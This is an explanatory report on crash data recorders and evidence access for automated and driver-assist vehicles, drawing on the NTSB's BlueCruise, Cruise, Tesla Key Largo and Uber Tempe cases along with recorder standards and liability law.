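Winfield's *ethical black box* would record more about the machine's decisions. In 2022 he and several colleagues published a draft open standard for social robots, which work among people in places such as care homes. Their recorder would store sensor readings, movements and control decisions in a published format that any investigator could read. They published the draft to invite comment, and no law requires anyone to follow it.

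IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including accident investigators, but does not prescribe a recorder. Broadly, the lower levels for investigators call for a record of what the system received and did, and the higher ones add its decisions and the reasons for them. A hospital buying a robot could specify a level in its contract. The highest levels are easier to reach with hand-written rules than with a neural network, because a program can log which rule it applied as the reason for a decision, and a neural network has no equivalent to record.

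### Two fatal crashes with hands-free Fords

The NTSB's investigation of two crashes in 2024 shows how much investigators depend on recordings that no law requires. On the evening of 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 miles an hour, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai in Philadelphia at 72 miles an hour and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had apparently broken down, and the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Prius both died.

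Both Fords were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. Investigators had five sources of data from each Ford.

| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module, containing the EDR | 5 seconds of speed, pedal and steering data | The same |
| Driver-monitoring module | 5 seconds of gaze data before impact and one image of the driver | The same |
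| BlueCruise module | Nothing about the crash | 2 seconds of detections before impact and six small road images |
| Continuous data sent to Ford | Part of the trip, ending 5½ minutes before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Driver-monitoring events sent to Ford | Alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact | An alert 26 seconds before impact |

The airbag modules recorded that automatic emergency braking was switched on but that the car had not requested braking. Storing these two facts separately is useful because it shows whether the driver had turned the function off or the car had detected nothing to brake for.

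In Philadelphia, the BlueCruise module also showed what the car had detected. Two seconds before impact, it reported a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, which had just swerved around the stopped cars. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it reported no vehicle at all. At 0.4 seconds, it reported the Hyundai 15 metres away with a confidence of 0, while emergency braking needs a confidence of 5. But a camera image from one second before impact shows the Hyundai about 30 metres ahead, with the outline of a person beside it. The image and the detections suggest that the software failed to recognise a car that was visible to the camera, but they do not show why.

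In San Antonio, nobody knows what the car detected, because the same module saved no data. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. The NTSB could not establish why the data was missing.

The Philadelphia car was travelling 27 miles an hour over the limit in a work zone, but Ford had designed the cars not to record whether a function that adjusts speed to the posted limit was on. The module stored only the two seconds before impact, too little to show whether the swerving car had hidden the Hyundai until the last moment. It recorded a request for a collision warning in the final 0.2 seconds, but not whether the driver received one.

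The other cars added little. The Honda was too old for investigators to download its airbag data, and the Prius recorded nothing because its ignition was off. The Hyundai's recorder confirmed that the car was stationary with its engine idling.

Investigators could not have determined that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help. Ford had to decrypt the data and needed a special tool from its supplier to read the driver-monitoring module.

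#### What the driver monitors got wrong

Ford's monitor treated a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the count. It rated the driver attentive throughout the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, although he looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. (The NTSB's factual account gives the forward glances as 0.4 seconds in total, but the figures in its analysis add up to 1 second and, with the screen glances, fill the five-second record exactly.) Using the earlier alerts as well, the NTSB calculated that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

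Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, uses a stricter test. To earn its top rating, a car must also detect when a driver's short glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

In Philadelphia, the monitor reported with high confidence that the driver was looking through the windscreen for the whole five seconds. The stored image showed her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held in the same place. The monitor classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen every time. The NTSB concluded that the driver had probably been using her phone, though it never obtained data from the phone. Without the image, investigators would have had little reason to question the monitor's output.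 The case is a good reason to store some of the input along with the software's interpretation of it.

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who relied too much on the automation and stopped paying attention. In San Antonio, the navigation screen probably distracted the driver, and the Ford's systems contributed to the crash by failing to detect and respond to the Honda. Alcohol also impaired the Philadelphia driver, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. The NTSB counted her speed as a contributing factor, along with Ford's failure to make its speed-limiting function work properly with BlueCruise.

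#### How Ford found out

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when its staff read a post by the driver on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. The Philadelphia car had placed an automatic emergency call, but the data Ford received about the call did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford's other data programmes did not transmit whether airbags had deployed, so Ford could not reliably use them to identify crashes.

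This helps explain the uneven crash statistics under the Standing General Order. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total, and listed data from its cars as the source for 83% of its reports. Ford reported 35 crashes, at most two of which came to light through data from its cars. The NTSB thinks differences between the systems may contribute but are unlikely to account for a gap this large.

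In a letter dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made three new recommendations to NHTSA. H-26-4 asks for better driver monitoring, and the other two concern data. Under H-26-2, every new car capable of Level 2 would have to notify its manufacturer of any crash that the Standing General Order covers. H-26-3 would extend the federal EDR rule to the automation. At a minimum, cars would record:

- whether the system was available
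- when it was engaged, and when it refused to engage
- alerts to the driver
- faults in emergency braking, collision warning, driver monitoring, lane-keeping functions and the automation itself

These items would show who was in control and what information the car gave the driver. The minimum list omits detected objects, confidence levels and images, which were the most informative data in Philadelphia. NHTSA would have to add them under the general heading of data "related to these systems".

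The NTSB had asked for similar recording rules in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a planned rule on the subject from its agenda.

### What the UN rules require

The UN rules of June 2026 would not have covered these Level 2 Fords. For automated driving systems, the rules change the DSSAD from a list of events into something closer to a flight recorder. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of data.

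*Time-stamped events* include switching the system on or off, leaving the operational design domain, and starting a fallback. TRL also lists severe system failures and unexpected handovers. These entries take up almost no storage, so the recorder can keep them for every trip. *Time-series data* describe the vehicle's motion and what its sensors picked up, and recording starts only after a trigger. TRL's example triggers are a collision and a fallback that the system itself initiates. The second would preserve some near misses.

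Whether to require camera images was one of the last points settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April proposal for the UN Regulation that would require recording them from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. A May entry, also titled *ADS* (2026), describes the same change to the parallel Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party adopted revised versions of the amendments later in May, before the final vote.

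Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs says people should be able to retrieve the data through a publicly standardised interface, whether the manufacturer stores them in the vehicle or elsewhere. The vehicle's display should also show when the automation was on or off, although data-protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. With such a display, a police officer could check at the roadside whether the automation had been on, a question that required Ford's engineers in the San Antonio and Philadelphia cases.

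Lorries are harder to equip with a crash-recording trigger because they are heavy. A 30-tonne lorry that hits a 90-kilogram cyclist at 50 kilometres an hour slows by only about 0.15 kilometres an hour. Potholes would also set off any trigger sensitive enough to detect that change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises a paper by the carmakers' and suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA, which calls several existing triggers unreliable signs of a crash. One of them, sudden deceleration, occurs too often for a recorder that has to keep its data for several months. The associations would rely on collisions that the system itself detects, together with either an airbag-type trigger or a new independent one. The independent trigger becomes essential if the system fails to detect the cyclist.

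China's mandatory standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. It covers what data the recorders store, how people read that data, information security, and crash resistance.

### How many seconds to keep

SAE International's J3197, a recommended practice for data loggers in automated vehicles, treats recording the five seconds before an event as enough. This is often reasonable for the car's view of the road. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 67 metres in five seconds, about twice the distance the UN's model driver would need to stop, so the recording includes the last opportunity to brake. Recording five seconds instead of two might also have shown whether the swerving car in Philadelphia had hidden the Hyundai.

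A five-second recording is too short to capture how the people involved behaved. In the San Antonio crash, those five seconds covered the final glances but neither of the two alerts, which came 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Records of the alerts survived only because Ford had randomly selected the car for a programme that transmitted them. A remote assistant's wrong answer could also come well before a collision.

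Recording time can vary by type of data. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* describes a proposal to make event data recorders (EDRs) keep drowsiness warnings from the last 600 seconds before a collision and distraction warnings from the last 240. Ten minutes of warnings take up less memory than a single photograph. The UN group on recorders plans the next two steps in EDR development for March 2027 and November 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

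#### The size of one event

A rough calculation for the taxi shows which data are expensive. The UN window for images lasts 14 seconds, and the calculation uses it for everything. For the cameras,

size = cameras × images per second × seconds × pixels × bytes per pixel / compression

Six two-megapixel cameras, each recording ten images a second at three bytes per pixel, would produce about 261 megabytes in 14.5 seconds if the images were compressed by a factor of 20. This estimate uses simple assumptions.

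| Data | Assumption | Size for 14 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, brakes, warnings and similar signals | 200 values of 4 bytes, 10 times a second | 0.1 MB |
| Detected objects and predictions | 100 objects with 50 values each, 10 times a second | 2.8 MB |
| Lidar | 1 million points a second, 16 bytes each | 224 MB |
| Images | As above | 261 MB |
| Total | | 488 MB |

A 64-gigabyte memory chip could hold about 130 such events. Lists of detected objects are especially worth recording because they take up less than 1% of the space and contain the answer to one of the most important questions. By comparison, each of Ford's road images had only 160 by 120 pixels, and the single image of the driver had 64 times as many.

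Compressing images changes their pixel values slightly, which can alter a network's output, so rerunning the network on compressed images may not reproduce the original decision. Uncompressed images from all six cameras would take up 5.2 gigabytes per event. A compromise would be to keep uncompressed images only for the last second or two before the trigger.

Sensitive triggers can fill the memory quickly. If hard braking triggered a recording ten times a day, six months of recordings would take about 880 gigabytes. Recording everything continuously would take about 125 gigabytes an hour.

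The recorder usually holds the last few seconds of data in working memory, constantly replacing old data with new, and copies them to permanent memory after a trigger. But a crash can easily cut the power, which erases working memory. Copying the seven seconds before impact at 100 megabytes a second takes about 2.4 seconds, so the recorder needs its own small power reserve. The cameras also need backup power to record the seven seconds after impact.

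### Clocks, tampering and crash damage

Investigators often have to combine data from several devices whose clocks disagree. Police put the Philadelphia crash at 3:20 a.m., but the car's data showed 3:16. The NTSB had to align the transmitted driver-monitoring data with data from the module in the car before it could determine when the alerts occurred relative to the impact. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day.

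Even a small clock error can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose one device logs that the brakes came on at 12.3 seconds and another logs that the driver looked up at 12.6. The car seems to have braked first. But if the second clock was half a second fast, the driver looked up first and may have pressed the pedal. UN Regulation No. 157 allows an error of one second in its time stamps, which is adequate for establishing who was in control over a long drive but not for the last moments before a crash. At 72 miles an hour, a car covers 32 metres in one second. Designers can avoid most of this trouble by sending all the devices one clock signal and logging any remaining offset.

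People also have to trust that nobody has altered the record. One method is a *hash chain*, in which the hash of each entry depends on the one before:

hash of entry i = H(entry i, hash of entry i − 1)

where H is a function that produces a completely different result if its input changes even slightly. If somebody edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of all later entries. A company that controls the recorder could recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outside body. That body can then detect changes without seeing the data. The method cannot reveal an event that the recorder never logged or a sensor reading that was wrong from the start.

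The memory must also survive the crash. Aircraft recorders must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 degrees Celsius. Rules for cars are much less strict. UN Regulation No. 157 requires data to remain readable after impacts as severe as those in standard crash tests, even without the car's main power supply. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the UN group had agreed on wording for power and communication failures but had not yet decided whether recorders should also resist fire.

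Sending data out of the vehicle is an alternative to heavy protection. Over a connection of 10 megabits a second, the taxi's 488 megabytes would take six and a half minutes, and a burning car may not last that long. The signals and the object list would take under three seconds, so the taxi should send those first.

### Logging rules for other machines

Outside road transport, European law is more specific about how long to keep logs than about what they must contain. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after sale, and supervise its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. These duties take effect with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems,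 in December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act specifies what logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The maker of a network that reads medical scans must decide whether to log the image, the score, or just the time and the version. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs in medicine, since a missed tumour can take a year to be discovered.

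The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires that machines whose behaviour can evolve on its own be able to record data about safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for a year. A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover five years after each upload. The regulation limits both records to proving compliance to an authority that makes a reasoned request. If a warehouse robot crushed a worker's hand, the decision data might exist but be unavailable to the worker under this rule.

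Companies could use a common standard to decide the details of what to record. ISO and IEC have been developing one on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, but it was still a draft in 2025.

### Privacy

A recorder detailed enough to explain a crash also collects a lot of data about people. A taxi's cameras film everyone on the pavement, and its location history can show who visited a clinic. Saving data only after a trigger avoids keeping most of this. Designers can also encrypt what is saved and delete it after a fixed period.

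Leaving data out altogether protects people's privacy more reliably but makes investigations harder. The UN rules for event data recorders, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. A stranger who obtains the file cannot use it to follow anyone. However, an investigator cannot tell from the file alone which car or crash it came from, and has to establish that by documenting how the recorder was removed from the wreck. Without the date and time, the file is also harder to match with other records.

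Consent rules can also leave crashes unreported. Ford's customers must agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, but they can withdraw consent later and keep using it. If automatic crash notices under H-26-2 depended on the same consent, the manufacturer would again learn of some crashes only from forums and telephone calls. A notice limited to the crash itself, the airbags' status and whether the automation was on would reveal much less than the gaze and location data Ford already collects. Regulators could reasonably require that notice and let owners decide whether to share the rest.

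## Obtaining the evidence after an accident

After a crash, data are usually stored in at least two places, on devices in the vehicle and on the manufacturer's or operator's servers. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Most other people need that person's consent or a court order to download the data. The Act does not cover data that the car has sent to its manufacturer. A pedestrian injured by the car controls neither set of data, so she depends on others to preserve them and needs a legal way to demand them.

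### From the crash scene to a readable copy

Suppose a driverless taxi has hit a man pushing a bicycle. Investigators would ideally work in this order:

1. Preserve the data in the taxi and on the company's servers. Cutting the power can erase working memory, while leaving the taxi running can overwrite older recordings, so someone who knows the recorder should choose the moment. The company also has to suspend automatic deletion, including deletion of messages to and from remote assistants.
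2. Freeze the software. The damaged taxi should accept no updates, and the company should set aside the exact network, map and settings that it was using. Other taxis can still receive a repair.
3. Establish custody. Everyone who handles the recorder signs for it. Engineers copy the whole memory, calculate the copy's hash and work only on duplicates, so that anyone can check later that nothing has changed.
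4. Request what is still missing, such as test results for that software version or records of similar events.
5. Decode the data. A memory chip may hold long rows of unlabelled numbers, and only the manufacturer may know which are speeds and which are detection scores. Ford had to decrypt its cars' data for the NTSB. Outside engineers can test such a translation against independent evidence, for example by comparing the decoded speed with a shop's security video.
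6. Decide what to publish, and when.

Mistakes in the first three steps are the hardest to correct because a court order cannot recover data that nobody kept. The company often carries out these steps alone, since its staff know the vehicle and may reach it within minutes.

### Who can demand the data

Aviation has the most developed system. Annex 13 to the international civil aviation treaty, which the UN agency ICAO maintains, makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and excludes blame and liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives, who may bring the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. Annex 13 also protects cockpit voice recordings and witness statements from disclosure, because pilots might otherwise keep quiet about their own mistakes. An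 authority can still allow disclosure if it decides that this matters more than the harm to future investigations.

No equivalent treaty covers cars. In the United States, an injured person, a safety investigator and a prosecutor may all want the same recording for different purposes, and they have different powers to obtain it.

| Route | What it can compel | What it keeps secret | Who helps to read the data |
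|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation by the NTSB | Access to the vehicle and records, and testimony under subpoena | Most evidence until it opens a public file, and some trade secrets after that | Companies that join the investigation |
| Defect investigation by NHTSA | Documents, data and written answers, with penalties for refusal | Business information whose release would harm the company | Mainly the manufacturer |
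| Police | The vehicle and its data, usually with a warrant | Most evidence until a prosecution | Commercial tools for common recorders, otherwise the manufacturer |
| Civil lawsuit | Documents, testimony and inspection of devices | Whatever a judge's protective order covers | Experts hired by each side |

The NTSB gets much of its technical help through its *party system*. It invites organisations that can contribute expertise, such as the manufacturer, to join the fact-finding, but excludes lawyers and insurers. Parties may propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis. This gives investigators access to people who understand the software, but those people work for a company with a stake in the result. Parties also agree not to release information about the investigation without permission. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View,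 California, because the company had published details. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

American law bars the NTSB's conclusions about cause from civil damages cases but allows its factual reports. The NTSB cannot order a recall. NHTSA can, but it looks for defects that affect a whole model, so it may close a case without fully explaining any single crash. Police investigators concentrate on whether a person committed a crime, and may stop once they have enough evidence against a driver. A lawsuit can examine one crash in more detail than any of these investigations, if the injured person can pay for experts or find a lawyer who will.

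Few crashes get a full safety investigation. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page, last updated in April 2026, lists two completed investigations of crashes that involved an automated driving system under development, in Las Vegas in 2017 and Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Two more investigations, both into Waymo's cars, were open, one for the school-bus event in Austin and one for the Santa Monica collision.

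### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled.

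Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services (Cruise, 2024).

#### What the car did and what Cruise knew

The software had misclassified the collision as a sideways impact. It was programmed to clear the lane after a minor collision, so the car started to pull over. In a technical analysis for Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent found that a side camera had the woman's lower legs in view throughout. The camera had therefore recorded the decisive evidence. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked her. The car stopped only when it detected interference with a wheel. Without that,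 its programming would have let it continue for up to 100 feet to find a safe place to stop.

The police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it back to its premises in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise's computers had a 45-second video from nine cameras ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28. Meanwhile, at 3:45 a.m., an engineer worked out from data at the remote-assistance centre that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in a company chat with 77 members. Staff discussed it at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 employees.

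#### What the regulators learned

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video to officials and answer any questions, but not to point out the dragging themselves. In notes for the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue".

| Recipient | First briefing, 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video kept freezing or going blank; no mention of dragging | The same afternoon |
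| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise and the DMV disagree about what it saw; no mention of dragging | 13 October |
| CPUC | Telephone call; no mention of dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | Video played properly, and officials asked about the movement | Watched it repeatedly on 3 October |

The DMV maintained that the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting remembered playing all of it, one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The DMV had to rely on memory because Cruise had shown the video by screen-share and had not handed over the file on the first day. The DMV then asked for footage from nine cameras, starting 60 seconds before the impact. Cruise first showed it a six-camera version without the lower front views,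 where the impact and the second movement were clearest.

The written record was also incomplete. NHTSA's order on crash reports calls for a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left primary responsibility for these reports to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he filed the first one. The second, a week later, stated that there were no updates. Only the third report, on 3 November, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward. Cruise also told journalists for most of 3 October that the car had stopped immediately, although its communications leaders already knew that it had moved again.

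Quinn Emanuel's lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. They found insufficient evidence that anyone had meant to mislead officials. Cruise sent NHTSA the whole video within hours, which makes it less likely that the company was trying to hide the dragging. But the lawyers also heard that Cruise staff had been relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. The lawyers worked for Cruise and General Motors, and they did not interview the regulators.

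#### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because of the omission and partly because of how the car had behaved. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems. It later paid three penalties, which came to about $2.1 million:

- $112,500 in a settlement with the CPUC, after first offering $75,000
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for the incomplete crash reports
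- $500,000 in a federal criminal case, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation

Cruise's admission in the criminal case is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's milder conclusion. The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, but the suspension shut Cruise out of its main market. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

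### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. While he was bending down to look for his dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

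The families' lawyers wanted the *collision snapshot*, the video and sensor data that the car stores after a crash. According to an August 2025 report in *The Washington Post*, Tesla said it did not have this data. The families then hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had studied Tesla's computers for years. He recovered data that Tesla had been unable to produce from a copy of the memory in the car's Autopilot computer. The files also indicated that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the snapshot on its servers.

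The families accused Tesla of hiding evidence. They used the data to argue that Autopilot had detected the obstacles ahead but had not warned McGee in time. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied that anyone had concealed it, and said the snapshot helped Tesla's defence. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The recovery shows that Tesla's statements about the data were wrong, but not whether the people who made them knew this.

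Both sides could therefore use the same recording, which neither had for most of the case. The deletion also left a trace. On many computers, deleting a file only marks its space as free, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. If somebody had repaired the car and put it back on the road, new recordings could have overwritten what remained.

Carscoops reports that Tesla blamed the driver alone at trial. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's compensatory damages at $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the total to about $243 million.

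In a decision made public on 20 February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). In July 2026 the Chamber filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry and that the punitive damages are excessive. Bloom's ruling is the latest known decision, so the verdict stands for now but is not final.

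### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The families in Florida could search for the missing data because American courts let each side demand much more evidence from the other than courts in many European countries do. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), partly closes this gap. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even without proof that they were careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026.

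If a driverless taxi in Paris hits a woman on a crossing and she sues its manufacturer, she still has to prove that the taxi was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. Two articles make this easier to prove.

Under Article 9, she first presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a bystander's video in which the taxi does not brake. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets, and can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters for learned systems because she could do little with unlabelled sensor data.

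Under Article 10, the court presumes that the taxi was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use

Once the injured woman has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Even if none of the three conditions is met, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that what she alleges is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a recording showing that she stepped out too late for any car to stop.

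The presumptions determine who loses when there is too little evidence, so a court may award damages without anyone finding out why the network missed her. The disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". She can sue up to three years after she knows, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is liable. A company that properly deleted its logs after six months may have nothing left to disclose, and courts will have to decide how to treat such cases. Her lawyer should therefore ask the company within days of the accident to preserve the data.

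A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a software update under its control introduced the defect after the sale. It can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. The defence may appeal to makers of learned components, because they cannot list everything a network will do. But even if a particular miss was hard to predict, the weakness behind it may have been discoverable, for example by testing with more wheelchair users.

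The new rules apply only to products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. If a taxi went into service in November 2026 and crashes in 2028, the old directive will generally still apply, and it has no comparable disclosure rules.

### Britain's planned inspectors

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds safety inspectors modelled on aviation accident investigators. Under section 61, their purpose will be to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, and it is "no part of that purpose" to establish blame or liability.

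The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, describes how inspectors might investigate near misses as well as collisions, without having to suspect the vehicle first. They could enter premises, demand evidence and appoint outside experts, but would use compulsion only as a last resort. Their recommendations would not be binding. A separate regulator would impose penalties, and a firewall would stop it from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. Each body would mostly collect its own evidence, although the inspectors could reuse data the regulator already had.

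The firewall should make engineers more willing to admit mistakes, but it could also leave the regulator unaware of a danger the inspectors have found, unless the inspectors publish a warning quickly. British inspectors cannot easily enforce a demand for recordings held on foreign servers, and the department asked for ideas on how to obtain them.

The inspectors are not yet at work, and the official online copy of section 61 marks it as "prospective", meaning not in force. *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*, by the law firm SHMA, explains that almost all of the Act depends on further regulations. The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026, and the government has been aiming to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Until then, the police would do most of the investigating after a serious crash, and they look for offences as well as causes.

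### Secrecy and public learning

Companies have understandable reasons to keep crash data private. Details of a network or its tests could help a competitor. Video may show an injured person or identify bystanders, and a frank internal analysis may become the main exhibit in a lawsuit. But a weakness in one company's cars may also exist in another's. Any robotaxi that moves out of the lane after a collision might drag someone, so every operator needed to know what had happened in San Francisco.

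Other operators could learn how Cruise's software failed without seeing its code. The recall report explained in a few sentences that the software could misidentify the type of collision and pull over when a person was lying in front of the car, which is enough information for a competitor to design a test. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold a network's weights than to withhold a description of how it failed.

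Checking such a description requires more access. An independent expert could examine the network and recordings on a secure computer at the company and publish only the conclusions. Courts can issue protective orders that let lawyers and experts read documents the public cannot. Cruise published Exponent's analysis with confidential passages blacked out. In each case, the public has to trust whoever saw the full material, so it matters who chose and paid that person.

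Insurers also want access to the data, partly to work out who should pay. *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, an article by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that the British government is considering giving them wider access, while manufacturers want any sharing to be proportionate. To decide who was driving, an insurer needs only to know when the automation was on, but to price insurance for a fleet, it needs data from many trips without a crash. Requiring separate permission for each use would expose less data.

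Settlements can permanently keep evidence out of open court, which makes it harder for the public to learn from an accident. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in the Benavides case, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If Tesla had settled, the public would probably have learned much less about the missing snapshot. A judge could let the parties keep the sum private but still require them to give the crash data to a safety agency.

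Publishing in stages reduces the conflict between speed and accuracy. Investigators can immediately warn other operators of an urgent danger, release the basic facts within weeks, and publish the evidence and their analysis once they have checked them. Under Annex 13, investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. Meanwhile, the company should not release selected extracts. The clip that Cruise showed to journalists was genuine, but it stopped before the dragging and misled people who saw it about the accident.

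Fear of liability is a stronger reason to protect witness statements than to protect recordings. An engineer may hold back if her words could make her employer lose a lawsuit, but the risk of a lawsuit doesn't change the images a camera records. A manufacturer could respond to that risk by designing its cars to record less, which is a reason for regulators to set by law the minimum data that a recorder must store.

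## Reconstructing an accident and testing its causes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how investigators turn recordings into an account of a crash. They put the records on one timeline, compare what the software detected with what was on the road, and estimate what would have happened if one thing had been different. They then rank the causes by importance, and the order depends partly on what the ranking is for.

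### Putting the records on one timeline

Investigators in Tempe had Uber's log, data from Volvo's modules, video from several cameras, and the records of a video-streaming service. These sources used separate clocks, so the first task is to find events that appear in more than one of them.

One shared event, such as the impact, gives the offset between two clocks. A second shared event also shows whether one clock runs faster. Suppose a taxi's computer logs a hard brake at 100.00 seconds and an impact at 400.00, while another car's dashcam shows them at 20.00 and 320.06. The dashcam's clock gains 0.06 seconds in 300, so

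taxi time = 100 + (dashcam time − 20) / 1.0002

Investigators can now place anything else in the dashcam video on the taxi's timeline, with some error. If the dashcam takes 15 images a second, the impact could have happened at any point in the 0.07 seconds between two images, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 0.9 metres.

Overlapping records also help investigators catch errors. The NTSB compared the vehicle's motion in Uber's log with the same data in Volvo's modules and found them consistent. The logged speeds can also be checked against distance. The final report puts the SUV about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and the logged speeds over those 3.9 seconds give a distance of about 249 feet. The small difference suggests that the logged times and speeds are correctly matched.

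### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The SUV was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected Herzberg. The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown), but it never labelled her as a pedestrian.

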